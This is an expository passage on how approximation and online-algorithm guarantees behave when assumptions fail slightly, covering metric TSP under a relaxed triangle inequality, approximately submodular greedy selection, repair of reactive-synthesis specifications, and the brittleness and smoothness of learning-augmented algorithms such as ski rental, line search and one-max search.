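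The *triangle inequality* rules out such inputs. It requires a direct trip to cost no more than a detour through one other city:

c(u, w) ≤ c(u, v) + c(v, w).

Distances on a map satisfy it, but air fares often don't. If a direct flight costs $330 and the two legs through a hub cost $150 each, the direct flight costs 1.1 times as much as the detour. The *relaxed triangle inequality* allows this up to a factor β:

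c(u, w) ≤ β[c(u, v) + c(v, w)].

*Approximate solutions to the Travelling Salesperson Problem on semimetric graphs* (2021) traces the use of this condition in optimisation to a 1994 paper by Bandelt, Crama and Spieksma on assignment problems. The smallest β that works for every three cities is a natural measure of the size of the violation, and a program can find it by checking every triple.

If the salesman may pass through a city twice, we can restore the triangle inequality by replacing each direct cost with the cost of the cheapest route. The relaxed version matters when extra stops are impossible. For example, a factory may have to make each of its products once, in an order that keeps the cost of switching between them low.

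### The step that needs the inequality

The simplest algorithm with a guarantee is the double-tree algorithm:

1. Find the cheapest set of links that connects all the cities, known as a minimum spanning tree.
2. Walk all the way around the tree, using each link twice.
3. Follow this walk, but skip every city already visited and go directly to the next new one.

Removing one link from the best tour leaves all the cities connected, so the tree costs no more than the best tour and the walk costs at most twice as much. This holds for any nonnegative costs. Only the third step needs the triangle inequality, which ensures that skipping cities never raises the cost. The ratio is therefore at most 2.

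Christofides' algorithm, from 1976, shortens the walk. A closed walk can use every link exactly once if each city has an even number of links. The algorithm therefore takes the cities with an odd number of links in the tree and adds the set of links with the smallest total length that joins them in pairs. These links are at most half as long in total as the best tour. If the best tour skips every city with an even number of links in the tree, the tour that remains splits into two pairings, made up of alternate links, and the shorter pairing is at most half the total length. The ratio is therefore 1.5. This was the best known ratio for over four decades, until *A (Slightly) Improved Approximation Algorithm for Metric TSP* (2020) lowered it by a tiny amount.

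Christofides' proof uses the triangle inequality twice, once to bound the length of the pairing and once for the final skips. Under the relaxed inequality, replacing two links with one can multiply the length by β. To replace four links, we replace each half with one link and then replace those two, which gives β². Each doubling of the number of links adds another factor of β, so replacing k links with one can multiply the length by β raised to the power log₂ k, rounded up. For 1,024 links, this factor is about 2.6 if β is 1.1, and 1,024 if β is 2.

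*Stability of Approximation in Discrete Optimization* (Hromkovič, 2004) constructs inputs on which this happens. The cities form a row, with neighbours at distance 1, cities two places apart at distance 2β, cities four places apart at distance 4β², and so on. The minimum spanning tree is the row itself. Only the two end cities have an odd number of links, so Christofides' algorithm joins them directly, using the longest link between any two cities. A much shorter tour goes out through every second city and comes back through the others.

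With 1,025 cities and β = 2, Christofides' tour has length 1,049,600 and the better tour has length 4,094, so Christofides' tour is at least 256 times as long as the optimal one. With β = 1.1 and the same number of cities, the ratio between the two tours is only about 1.6, but it grows with the number of cities and reaches 3.5 at about a million. With β = 1, both tours are optimal.

### Keeping the skips short

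The obvious repair is to choose a tour that skips only short paths. Hromkovič uses a theorem of the mathematician Milan Sekanina, which implies that every tree has a tour in which each step replaces a path of at most three links. The tour can also be chosen so that these paths together use every link exactly twice. Their total length is then at most twice that of the best tour, as in the double-tree algorithm, and replacing a path with a direct step multiplies its length by at most β². This gives a ratio of 2β² for any number of cities.

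Thomas Andreae and Hans-Jürgen Bandelt had already obtained a better bound of 1.5β² + 0.5β in 1995 by choosing more carefully which links to replace. Andreae improved this to β² + β in 2001.

In *Towards the Notion of Stability of Approximation for Hard Optimization Tasks* (1999), Hans-Joachim Böckenhauer, Hromkovič and three co-authors modified Christofides' algorithm to join the odd-degree cities by shortest paths rather than direct links. The best tour contains two sets of paths that pair up these cities, so the shorter set is at most half as long as the tour, even without the triangle inequality. The final ratio is 1.5β². In *Analysis of a near-metric TSP approximation algorithm* (2013), Krug found that the original implementation could return an invalid tour, corrected the error, and showed with a worst-case example that 1.5 is the best constant this algorithm can guarantee.

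All these bounds grow with the square of β. Michael Bender and Chandra Chekuri achieved a ratio of 4β in *Performance guarantees for the TSP with a parameterized triangle inequality* (2000). They start from a network that stays connected when any one city is removed, which allows a tour whose steps each replace at most two links. The network is longer than a tree, but each step is at most β times as long as the links it replaces.

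*An Improved Approximation Algorithm for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (Mömke, 2014) lowered the bound for small β. The algorithm first finds a closed walk that passes through each city at most twice and costs at most 1.5 times as much as the best tour, whatever the costs between cities are. It then arranges the skips so that the factor β² applies to at most half the cost of the walk and β to the rest. The resulting bound is 1.5 × (β + β²)/2 = 0.75β + 0.75β².

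| Algorithm | Ratio | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreae and Bandelt | 1.5β² + 0.5β | 2 | 7 | 15 | 40 |
| Andreae | β² + β | 2 | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| Böckenhauer and colleagues | 1.5β² | 1.5 | 6 | 13.5 | 37.5 |
| Bender and Chekuri | 4β | 4 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Mömke | 0.75β + 0.75β² | 1.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 22.5 |

Before Mömke's result, the best guarantee came from the modified Christofides algorithm for β up to 2, from Andreae's between 2 and 3, and from Bender and Chekuri's above 3. Mömke's algorithm has the best guarantee of the five up to β = 13/3, or about 4.3. Bender and Chekuri's has the best at β = 5, although it has the worst in the table when the triangle inequality holds exactly. In practice, one can run several of the algorithms and keep the shortest tour. This achieves the lowest ratio at every β and doesn't require knowing β.

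The guarantee also improves when the costs satisfy a stronger triangle inequality, with β below 1. This happens, for example, when the costs include the time the salesman spends with each customer, because a detour then always adds a visit. Liu, Spalding-Jamieson and Zheng (2026), in *Improved Approximation and Hardness Bounds for β-TSP*, compute two tours and return the shorter one. The bound for one tour improves as the links to each city's nearest neighbour get longer, and the bound for the other improves as they get shorter, so the two bounds can't both be bad. The ratio is 1.10 at β = 0.6 and 1.36 at β = 0.8, down from 1.17 and 1.45. It approaches 1.5 as β approaches 1, where Mömke's curve begins.

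### How much loss is unavoidable?

Bender and Chekuri also proved that, for some constant ε₀ > 0, it is NP-hard to achieve a ratio of 1 + ε₀β for all β ≥ 1. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can have a ratio that grows more slowly than β.

The newer hardness result from Liu, Spalding-Jamieson and Zheng shows why. They consider inputs in which every link costs 1 or 2. Some have a tour with hardly any 2s, while in others at least about 5 in every 2,634 links of any tour cost 2. They prove that telling these two kinds of input apart is NP-hard. If we raise every 2 to 2β, the relaxed inequality still holds, because any detour costs at least 2. The best tour, which has n links, still costs about n in the first kind of input, but at least about n[1 + 5(2β − 1)/2,634] in the second. An algorithm with an approximation ratio smaller than the expression in brackets could therefore tell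 them apart.

The slope of this lower bound is very small, though. At β = 5, the argument rules out only ratios below about 1.017, while the best guarantee in the table is 20. If P ≠ NP, the best achievable ratio must grow in proportion to β, but the constant could be anywhere in a wide range. Mömke conjectures that a ratio of 1.5β is achievable.

### Stability of approximation

Böckenhauer and colleagues turned this case into a general definition. They measure how far an input violates the assumption, assigning zero to every input that meets it. An approximation algorithm is *stable* if, for every r, its ratio on inputs with a violation of at most r has an upper bound that doesn't depend on input size. With β − 1 as the measure, Christofides' algorithm is unstable and all the repaired algorithms are stable.

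The definition usefully separates loss caused by the violation from loss caused by the size of the problem. But an unstable algorithm isn't necessarily bad in practice. If β = 1.01 and there are a million cities, the longest possible skip multiplies the length by at most 1.01²⁰, or 1.22. The pairing in Christofides' algorithm is then at most 0.61 times as long as the best tour, so the final ratio is at most 1.61 × 1.22, or about 1.96. Mömke's algorithm guarantees a better ratio, 1.52, but someone with a working Christofides program might reasonably keep using it.

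Stability also doesn't imply that a small violation causes only a small loss. A program could run Christofides' algorithm when β is exactly 1 and Bender and Chekuri's when β is larger. It would be stable, but even the smallest violation would raise its guaranteed ratio from 1.5 to 4. Mömke's bound rises without such a jump, by about 0.0225 for each 0.01 increase in β near β = 1.

Whether an algorithm is stable also depends on how the violation is measured. The study of semimetric graphs considers a *polygon inequality*, which limits the length of a direct trip to some factor times the length of any detour, however many stops it has. Each skip in the double-tree algorithm is then at most that factor times as long as the path it replaces, so the algorithm's ratio is at most twice the factor and it is stable without modification. But in Hromkovič's rows of cities, the factor grows with the number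 of cities, so under the new measure the growth appears in the violation size instead of the ratio.

Another option is to count the violations and ignore how large they are. Bampis, Escoffier and Xefteris (2024), in *Improved FPT Approximation for Non-metric TSP*, let k be the number of triangles that break the triangle inequality. At most 3k cities belong to such triangles. Their algorithm tries every order in which the best tour could visit these cities and, for each order, every choice of which consecutive ones it visits with no other city in between. It then adds the remaining cities with a method similar to Christofides'. The resulting tour is at most 2.5 times as long as the best one for every k, but the running time rises very steeply with k. The number of arrangements to try can be as high as (3k)! × 8^k, which is 48 for one bad triangle, 46,080 for two and about 186 million for three.

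A single wrong number can make k large. If one link among 100 cities costs far more than any detour, it breaks the inequality in 98 triangles, and every city belongs to at least one of them. Removing the city at either end of the link would eliminate all 98 violations. Bampis and colleagues report that Zhou, Li and Guo also studied k′, the number of cities one would have to remove, and found a ratio of 6k′ + 9 with a running time that is manageable for small k′. With the single bad link, the ratio is 15. A 1 percent violation in every triangle hardly affects a bound that depends on β, but it makes both counts useless. As with nearly sorted lists, the best measure depends on how the violation arose.

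### When returns diminish only approximately

Some algorithms need no changes when the structure they rely on weakens. Suppose a hospital can afford k of the many available diagnostic tests and wants the most informative set. The *greedy* algorithm picks the most informative test first, then repeatedly adds the test that contributes most to those already chosen. The value of a set is called *submodular* if it has diminishing returns, meaning that a test never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. In 1978, Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved that if the value is submodular and adding a test never reduces it, the greedy set has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the value of the best set.

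The proof bounds the gap between the greedy set's value and the best value after each pick. Adding all k tests of the best set would close this gap. If returns diminish, the gains from adding each of those tests separately sum to at least the gain from adding them together, so at least one test closes at least 1/k of the gap by itself. The greedy pick does at least as well, so after k picks the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the best value, which is less than 1/e.

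Only one step uses diminishing returns, and it is easy to weaken. In 2011, Abhimanyu Das and David Kempe defined the *submodularity ratio* γ as the largest number for which

sum of the separate gains ≥ γ × joint gain

always holds. It is 1 for submodular functions and lower when some items are worth more together than separately. Each pick now closes at least γ/k of the gap, so the greedy set has at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best value:

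| γ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed share of the best value | 63% | 59% | 53% | 39% | 22% | 10% |

Suppose two tests are worth 2.5 each alone but 10 together, because each is hard to interpret without the other. Two other tests are worth 2.6 each, whatever else the hospital buys. The first pair's separate gains add up to half their joint gain, so γ is 0.5. With a budget of two tests, the greedy algorithm picks the two worth 2.6 and gets 5.2 out of a possible 10, or 52 percent, which is above the guaranteed 39 percent.

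The greedy guarantee degrades gracefully, while Christofides' does not, because their proofs use their assumptions differently. Christofides' proof shortcuts a long path by applying the relaxed triangle inequality repeatedly, each time to links produced by earlier applications, so the factors multiply. The greedy proof measures the actual remaining gap after each pick, so an error in one round isn't multiplied in the next.

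However, γ is much harder to measure than β. Finding β requires checking every triple of cities, but finding γ directly from its definition requires checking exponentially many sets. For choosing variables in linear regression, Das and Kempe derived a lower bound on γ from how strongly the variables are correlated. This bound can be far below the true value, and other applications may have no useful bound at all.

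### Guarantees that are logical statements

A logical statement is either true or false, so it cannot get gradually worse as a ratio can. This causes a problem in *reactive synthesis*, in which a program constructs a controller from a formal specification. The specification usually says that if the environment meets certain assumptions, the controller will meet certain guarantees. In logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so once an assumption has failed, any behaviour satisfies the specification.

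*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) illustrates this with an arbiter that gives two devices access to a shared connection on a chip. The arbiter must eventually grant every request, never grant both devices access at once, and grant nothing while the connection is locked. No controller can guarantee all this if the connection might stay locked forever, so the specification assumes that it is never locked. If it is locked even for a moment, the controller might well continue to work normally, but the proof no longer rules out that it will ignore every request or let both devices in at once from then on.

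Roderick Bloem and co-authors proposed a remedy that limits guarantee failures in proportion to assumption failures. As Georgescu and colleagues describe it, both kinds of failure carry penalties, and the penalty for failed guarantees must be at most k times the penalty for failed assumptions. If every failure has a penalty of 1 and k is 2, a controller whose assumptions fail at three moments may break its guarantees at no more than six. In a related approach, Ehlers and Topcu require the controller to tolerate short bursts of assumption failures, as long as the bursts are far enough apart and eventually stop.

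Paulo Tabuada and Daniel Neider changed the logic itself. In their *Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (2016), the statement "p always holds" has five possible truth values:

1. p holds at every moment.
2. p fails at first or occasionally, but holds at every moment from some point on.
3. p keeps failing, but also holds again and again forever.
4. p holds at some moments, but only finitely many.
5. p never holds.

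An if-then statement is fully true only if the "then" part has a value at least as good as that of the "if" part. If the connection in the arbiter example is locked a few times and then never again, the rule against double access may also fail a few times but must hold from some point on. This rules out a controller that misbehaves forever after one fault. It doesn't limit how long recovery takes, and it doesn't distinguish one fault from a million, as long as the faults eventually stop. Bloem's approach counts the faults, but someone has to decide how much each fault counts.

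Georgescu and colleagues change the specification after a failure. Their method starts from a record of what the environment did and weakens the violated assumptions until they allow that behavior. It can make an assumption apply in fewer situations, add an alternative way to satisfy it, or require something to happen eventually instead of immediately. If no controller can meet the guarantees under the new assumptions, the method finds how the environment could prevent every controller from meeting them, then weakens the guarantees in the same ways until a controller can meet them.

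The method keeps the strongest guarantees it can, then chooses the strongest assumptions that still fit what happened. Choosing strong assumptions is unusual, since a controller that relies on weaker ones works in more environments. Georgescu and colleagues argue that one observed failure is little evidence of which other failures to expect. Weakening the assumptions in the wrong direction may later force the designer to give up a guarantee that a more cautious change would have preserved.

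For the arbiter, an earlier method dropped both the assumption that the connection is never locked and the rule against granting access while it is locked. A better repair assumes only that the connection always becomes available again eventually, so the controller can wait and still meet every guarantee. Georgescu and colleagues also mention the assumption that the connection is unlocked whenever the arbiter grants access. This is much less convincing, because it is logically equivalent to the guarantee it is meant to preserve, that the arbiter grants nothing while the connection is locked.

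They tested the method on five small specifications from the literature: the arbiter, a lift, a mine pump and two traffic systems. They compared it with a simpler method that deletes violated assumptions and then removes as few guarantees as possible. The simpler method lost guarantees in three of the five cases. The new method kept guarantees equivalent to the original ones in all five, and its assumptions were always stronger than those left after deletion. These results are encouraging, but the team compared the method with a weak alternative and used their own definition of a better specification. They also didn't test how the resulting controllers cope with further surprises.

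The mine pump shows why such a test would matter. The pump must run when the water is high and stop when there is methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together, but they can. Without this assumption, the simpler method has to drop one of the two rules, and the resulting controller either always runs the pump or never does. A sensible engineer would probably run the pump in high water unless there is methane.

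According to the reported results, the learned specification instead keeps both original rules. But the pump can't be on and off at the same time, so a controller can meet both rules only if the weakened assumption still lets it prevent high water and methane from occurring together. The specification can't establish whether the real mine satisfies that assumption.

The search also takes a lot of computation. The mine pump's specification has only three assumptions and three guarantees, yet the method examined 4,571 candidate specifications before selecting one. For the arbiter, it examined 831. Georgescu and colleagues say the method is currently too slow to repair a controller while it is running, so engineers would have to anticipate failures and compute the repairs in advance.

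## Does the best result under perfect conditions cost stability under imperfect ones?

A program that makes the best possible use of a perfect forecast may do very badly when the forecast is off by a fraction of a percent, just as the mean loses its advantage when data are slightly contaminated.

An *online* algorithm must make decisions before seeing its whole input. With no information about the future, it must guard against every possibility, which makes its competitive ratio high. In 2018, Thodoris Lykouris and Sergei Vassilvitskii, and separately Manish Purohit, Zoya Svitkina and Ravi Kumar, analysed online algorithms that also receive a prediction with no guarantee of accuracy, typically from a machine-learning model. Researchers now call these *learning-augmented algorithms*.

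Let x be the true value of the unknown quantity and y the prediction. Two numbers describe such an algorithm at the extremes:

- Its *consistency* is its worst ratio over all x when the prediction is exact, so that y = x.
- Its *worst-case bound* is its worst ratio over all x and all y, however wrong the prediction is. Most papers call this "robustness".

An algorithm is *Pareto-optimal* if no other algorithm improves either consistency or robustness without making the other worse. Neither number gives a bound specific to a prediction that is off by 1 percent. That requires *smoothness*, a bound that starts at the consistency and worsens continuously as the prediction error grows.

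Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, also give a formal definition of the opposite property. An algorithm with worst-case bound r is *brittle* if, for every ε > 0,

the worst ratio over all x and y with |x − y| ≤ εx equals r.

For a brittle algorithm, knowing that the error is below a millionth of a percent gives no better guarantee than knowing nothing about it.

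### Renting or buying skis

The standard first example is ski rental. Someone will ski for an unknown number of days, and can rent skis for $20 a day or buy them at any point for $200. With hindsight, buying at the start is best if the season lasts more than ten days, and renting is best if it is shorter. Without a prediction, the best deterministic rule is to rent for ten days and then buy. At worst, this costs $400 when the best choice would have cost $200, a ratio of 2.

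Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar added a prediction of the season's length and a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust. If the prediction is at least ten days, the skier buys after 10λ days. If it is shorter, the skier waits until day 10/λ to buy.

With λ = 0.5, a skier who expects a long season buys after five days and spends $300 in total, which is 1.5 times the best possible cost if the season really is long. If it ends just after the purchase, the best cost was $100, so the ratio is 3. A skier who expects a short season buys after 20 days, and a long season then costs $600 instead of $200, which is again a ratio of 3. The general formulas are 1 + λ for the consistency and 1 + 1/λ for the worst-case bound:

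| λ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.1 |
| Worst-case bound | 2 | 3 | 5 | 11 |

Alexander Wei and Fred Zhang later proved that these pairs are Pareto-optimal. The skier has to choose λ before knowing the size of the error. Going from λ = 0.25 to 0.1 improves the consistency by only 0.15 but adds 6 to the worst-case bound, so trusting a forecast that much is worthwhile only if it is very good.

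### A target just past the turning point

In the line search problem, a searcher in a long corridor looks for an object at an unknown distance in an unknown direction. The ratio is the distance walked divided by the distance to the object. Without a prediction, the best deterministic strategy is to walk in alternating directions, returning to the start each time and doubling the distance on each trip. Its ratio is at most 9.

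Spyros Angelopoulos found a Pareto-optimal way to use a prediction of the object's position. The trips still alternate and grow by a factor b, but the searcher scales them so that one trip ends exactly at the predicted position. The consistency is (b + 1)/(b − 1) and the worst-case bound is 1 + 2b²/(b − 1). With b = 2, these are 3 and 9, so the prediction can cut the ratio by two thirds without raising the worst case. With b = 3, the consistency improves to 2, but the worst-case bound rises to 10.

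Suppose b = 2 and the prediction is 100 metres to the right. The earlier trips, most recent first, are 50 metres left, 25 metres right, 12.5 metres left and so on, which add up to nearly 200 metres there and back. If the object is exactly where predicted, the searcher walks another 100 metres and finds it after about 300.

If the object is at 101 metres, the searcher turns around one metre in front of it. The searcher walks back, completing a 200-metre round trip, then walks 200 metres to the left and back, which adds 400 metres. The searcher then walks right again and reaches the object after about 900 metres in total, or about 8.9 times the object's distance from the start. This ratio approaches 9 as the object gets closer to the turning point, for example one centimetre beyond it. Benomar and Perchet prove that the algorithm is therefore brittle.

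A prediction that is slightly too long does hardly any harm. If the prediction is 100 metres and the object is at 95, the searcher finds it on the same trip, with a ratio of about 3.1. Even a prediction that is 75 percent too short can be harmless. If the prediction is 25 metres and the object is at 100, the last three trips go 25 metres right, 50 left and 100 right, and the ratio is again 3. But a prediction that is only 1 percent too short nearly triples the distance.

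Walking 5 percent further than the prediction moves the jump in the ratio but doesn't remove it. The ratio for an exact prediction rises only from 3 to 3.1, and the change works well if the prediction is never more than about 5 percent short. But if the object is slightly beyond the extended trip, the ratio is again close to 9.

Benomar and Perchet instead lengthen the prediction by multiplying it by 1 + ρξ, where ρ is a setting between 0 and 1 and ξ is a random number that is at least t with probability 1/(1 + t)². The average of ξ is 1, so with ρ = 1 the searcher aims on average for twice the predicted distance. If the prediction is then 5 percent short, the searcher still gets past the object about 90 percent of the time.

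With b = 2 and ρ = 1, the expected ratio is at most 5 plus 12 times the relative error when the prediction is too short, or 5.6 at an error of 5 percent. When the prediction is too long, the expected ratio is at most 5 plus 4 times the relative error. The ratio itself never exceeds 9, because the original bound holds for every prediction, including a randomly altered one.

| Setting | Exact | 1% short | 5% short | 10% short |
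|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random change | 3 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 8.2 |
| ρ = 0.1, at most | 3.2 | 4.4 | 9 | 9 |
| ρ = 0.5, at most | 4 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| ρ = 1, at most | 5 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 6.2 |

The first row gives actual ratios for distant objects, and the others give guaranteed upper limits on the expected ratio. The best ρ depends on the error one expects. Someone whose predictions are usually within 1 percent would do better with a value somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5 than with ρ = 1. In simulations with b = 2.5, Benomar and Perchet also found that small values of ρ did best when predictions were exact and worst when they were slightly short.

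### Where brittleness is unavoidable

Elenter, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove in *Overcoming Brittleness in Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms* that every Pareto-optimal algorithm for one-way trading is brittle. Proving this for only one algorithm would not rule out another that is equally good at the extremes and smooth in between.

In one-way trading, a trader has to convert a sum of dollars into euros. Exchange rates arrive one at a time, and at each rate the trader can convert any part of the remaining dollars but can't undo a conversion. Any dollars left at the end are converted at the last rate. If all rates are between 1 and 100, the best competitive ratio without a prediction is about 3.63.

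Suppose the trader also receives a prediction of the highest rate. In *Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Conversion Problems* (2021), Bo Sun and four co-authors worked out the best trade-off between consistency and the worst-case bound. According to their formula, a trader who accepts a worst-case bound of 4 can get a consistency of 2.67.

To keep the bound of 4, the trader must convert a minimum amount at each new high, in case the rate falls to 1 immediately afterwards. If an algorithm converted more than this minimum just below the predicted peak, moving the excess to the peak would improve its result for an exact prediction and keep the same worst-case bound, so the algorithm wouldn't be Pareto-optimal. For the predictions that determine the consistency, a Pareto-optimal trader therefore converts only the minimum just below the peak. If the rate stops there and collapses,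 the ratio is exactly 4, which is worse than the 3.63 available without a prediction.

Elenter and colleagues suggest letting the user specify what should happen in between. The user sets a *profile*, a step function that gives the highest acceptable ratio for each range of actual peaks. An algorithm then checks whether any trading strategy can meet the profile and, if so, produces one. For example, a trader could ask for the best ratio that holds whenever the peak is within 10 percent of the prediction, provided the ratio never exceeds 4. The ratio for an exact prediction will be worse than 2.67, but the trader gets a known guarantee when the prediction is slightly off.

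### Where smoothness is free in both bounds

In one-max search, the trader has a single item and must sell it at one price. Suppose again that prices are between 1 and 100 and that a trader who accepts no price gets 1. Without a prediction, the best deterministic rule is to accept the first price of at least 10. The trader then always gets more than a tenth of the highest price if prices stay below 10, and at least a tenth of it if they don't.

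With a prediction of the highest price, the best trade-offs are the pairs of consistency and worst-case bound whose product is 100, such as a consistency of 4 and a worst-case bound of 25. For that pair, the trader's acceptance threshold must be between 4 and 25. With a lower threshold, the trader might sell below 4 before the price reaches 100, and with a higher one, the trader might reject prices above 25 and end up with 1. For predictions of at least 4, the threshold must also be between a quarter of the prediction and the prediction itself.

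Sun and co-authors chose a threshold that meets these conditions but jumps from about 8.6 to 25 when the prediction reaches 25, and stays there for higher predictions. If the prediction is 25 and the price peaks at 24.9, the trader doesn't sell at the peak and gets 1. Benomar and Perchet proved that this algorithm is brittle and repaired it by making the threshold random. At a moderate setting (ρ = 1), this cuts both guarantees to 63 percent of what they were, so the ratios rise from 4 and 25 to about 6.3 and 40.

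That loss turned out to be unnecessary. *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* (Benomar, Croissant and colleagues, 2025) removes the jump by letting the threshold rise linearly, from 4 at a prediction of 4 to 25 at a prediction of 100. A prediction of 25 then gives a threshold of 8.6. If the price peaks at 24.9, the trader has sold for at least 8.6, and the ratio is at most 2.9.

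This rule is deterministic and keeps the bounds of 4 and 25. If the prediction is off by a factor of k in either direction, the ratio is at most 4 × k^1.32, which is about 4.3 for k = 1.05 and 10 for k = 2. The guarantee is therefore better than that of a trader without a prediction as long as the prediction is within a factor of two. Benomar and colleagues also prove that no deterministic algorithm with the same two bounds can have a smaller exponent.

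The straight-line rule does worse on some exact predictions, although neither of its bounds is worse. When the prediction of 25 is exact, Sun's rule sells at 25 and the straight-line rule may sell at 8.6. The consistency stays at 4 because it measures only the worst case among exact predictions, which is a prediction of 100. Both rules then set the threshold at 25, so the sale is the same whether the price peaks at 99 or 100. In one-way trading, the hardest predictions leave no room for such an error, because the trader has to save money for the exact rate predicted.

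Ski rental can also be made smooth without weakening its guarantees. With λ = 0.5, a skier who expects a short season can buy at any point from day 10 to day 20 without affecting the consistency of 1.5 or the worst-case bound of 3. Buying on day 10 lets a small prediction error cause a jump in the ratio. If the prediction is 9.9 days and the season lasts exactly ten, the skier pays for ten days of rental and then for the skis, and the ratio is 2. That is below the bound of 3, so the rule isn't brittle in the formal sense, but it isn't smooth either. Waiting until day 20 removes the jump, and the ratio is then at most 1.5 plus 1.5 times the error divided by the best possible cost.

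Waiting longer to buy can worsen the average ratio. Suppose the prediction falls on the correct side of ten days with probability 0.8, and the season is long. A skier with a correct prediction has a ratio of 1.5. A skier with a wrong prediction has a ratio of 2 after buying on day 10, but 3 after waiting until day 20. The average is therefore 1.6 with the day 10 purchase and 1.8 with the day 20 purchase. Benomar and Perchet prove that buying earlier gives a guarantee on the average ratio that is at least as good, regardless of how accurate the predictions are.

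When predictions are right only half the time, the formula still gives an expected ratio of at most 1.81 with the best settings, compared with 2 for the best deterministic rule without a prediction. The skier is in effect tossing a coin between an early and a late purchase, and this randomness reduces the average harm from an unlucky season length. Some of the benefit of a prediction may therefore not depend on its accuracy.

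### What counts as a small error?

Definitions of "smoothness" differ. Benomar and colleagues require a bound that changes continuously with the error. The survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the bound never falls as the error grows, because many published bounds have steps. The unrepaired line search algorithm meets the second definition, with a guarantee of 3 at zero error and 9 at any other. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the term is not standardised and that a Pareto-optimal pair of bounds may not be informative about small errors. They also point out that smoothness doesn't imply a worst-case bound, since a guarantee can worsen continuously without limit.

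Even with an agreed definition of smoothness, two results are comparable only if they use the same error measure. In *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance*, Dallot, Emek and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers choose the measure for each problem by intuition, and sometimes use different measures for the same problem. For a cache, which keeps recently used pages in fast memory, some papers compare predicted and actual request times, while others count the differences between predicted and ideal cache contents. A measure chosen to suit the analysis can make an algorithm look better than it is.

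Dallot and colleagues propose a measure that works for any problem. At each step, the algorithm receives a suggested decision, which is bad with probability β and good otherwise. An adversary who knows the whole input chooses the bad suggestions. Setting β to 0 gives the consistency, setting it to 1 gives the worst-case bound, and the values in between show how performance declines.

An existing randomised algorithm can also use suggestions by following them with probability τ at each step and otherwise ignoring them. For a cache of 100 pages, a standard algorithm has a competitive ratio of about 10.4. With τ = 0.5, the guaranteed ratio is 4 if all suggestions are good and about 20.7 if all are bad. The guarantees also hold separately for every stretch of the input, which is useful if the predictor's accuracy changes over time.

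Like contamination in statistics, β measures how many suggestions are bad, not how far off they are. This makes sense for a long series of decisions but hides brittleness when there is only one prediction. In line search, a prediction that is exact with probability 1 − β and arbitrarily bad otherwise gives an expected ratio of at most 3 + 6β. This bound rises smoothly with β, even though the algorithm can lose nearly all the benefit of a prediction that is off by one metre. Dallot and colleagues accept that their model gives deceptively simple guarantees for one-shot problems such as ski rental, which traditional error measures describe better.

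### Which curve should one prefer?

Two algorithms can have the same consistency and worst-case bound but perform differently in between, and each may be better for some prediction errors. Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi (2025) propose ways to choose between such algorithms in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms*. Some of their criteria compare an algorithm with an ideal one that knows the input but must meet the same worst-case bound. One criterion minimises the largest performance gap between the algorithm and this ideal over all errors, and another minimises the average gap. The user can give more weight to small errors.

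Their other criterion comes from finance and requires a probability distribution for the unknown value. The *conditional value-at-risk* is the average result over the worst 1 − α fraction of cases. It equals the ordinary average when α = 0 and approaches the worst result as α approaches 1. A trader who can afford to lose occasionally would choose a small α.

The experiments tested these criteria on one-max search with prices from 1 to 1,000, a worst-case bound of 100, predictions between 10 and 100, and errors of up to 90 percent. Every price sequence rose to its peak and then fell to 1.

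| Rule for setting the threshold | Average ratio | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest maximum gap | 4.4 | 15.6 |
| Smallest average gap | 4.4 | 20.5 |
| Value-at-risk, α = 0.1 | 9.8 | 35.8 |
| Sun's Pareto-optimal rule | 4.6 | 13.9 |
| Threshold equal to the prediction | 15.7 | 28.0 |
| Allow for the largest possible error | 10.0 | 5.5 |

Setting the threshold equal to the prediction is also Pareto-optimal and is the most brittle rule in the table. It has by far the worst average ratio, but it earns more than twice as much as the rule that allows for the largest error. The prediction averages 55. The price reaches it about half the time, and otherwise the trader gets 1, so the average profit is about 28. Failures weigh heavily in the average ratio, but a trader who makes many similar trades and cares about total earnings could reasonably prefer this rule to the smoother ones.

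The value-at-risk rule does better than the most brittle rule in both columns, but it has the advantage of being given the distribution of the peak. The two columns also use different error distributions. For the ratios, all errors in the range are equally likely, while for the profits, small errors are more common.

The ski rental test supports the finding about smoothness and averages. With a worst-case bound of 5, the Pareto-optimal rule that buys on day 10 when a short season is predicted had an average ratio of 1.68, while the smoothest version, which waits until day 40, had 2.22. The rules based on the new criteria all averaged between about 1.34 and 1.37, but unlike the older rules, they used information about the range of errors.

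### Is the worst case rare?

One could object that an algorithm can be brittle in theory and still work well in practice, because the bad cases require an unlikely coincidence. In the trading problems, the price has to rise continuously, peak just below the prediction, and then collapse to the lowest possible level. Elenter and colleagues themselves say that such worst-case sequences never occur in real markets.

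The experiments only partly resolve the objection. On 100 artificial sequences with peaks within 10 percent of the prediction, the profile-based algorithm did 20 to 50 percent better than the Pareto-optimal one when the peak was below the prediction, and 10 to 20 percent worse when it was above. The average gain was 22 percent, but all 100 sequences ended in a collapse.

The experiments also used 20 sequences of Bitcoin prices recorded every minute. The profile-based algorithm did better on 12 of them, by roughly 15 to 30 percent, and worse on eight, by at most about 10 percent. This is some evidence that smoothness helps with real prices, mostly because the gains were larger than the losses, since doing better on 12 of 20 is close to what chance would produce.

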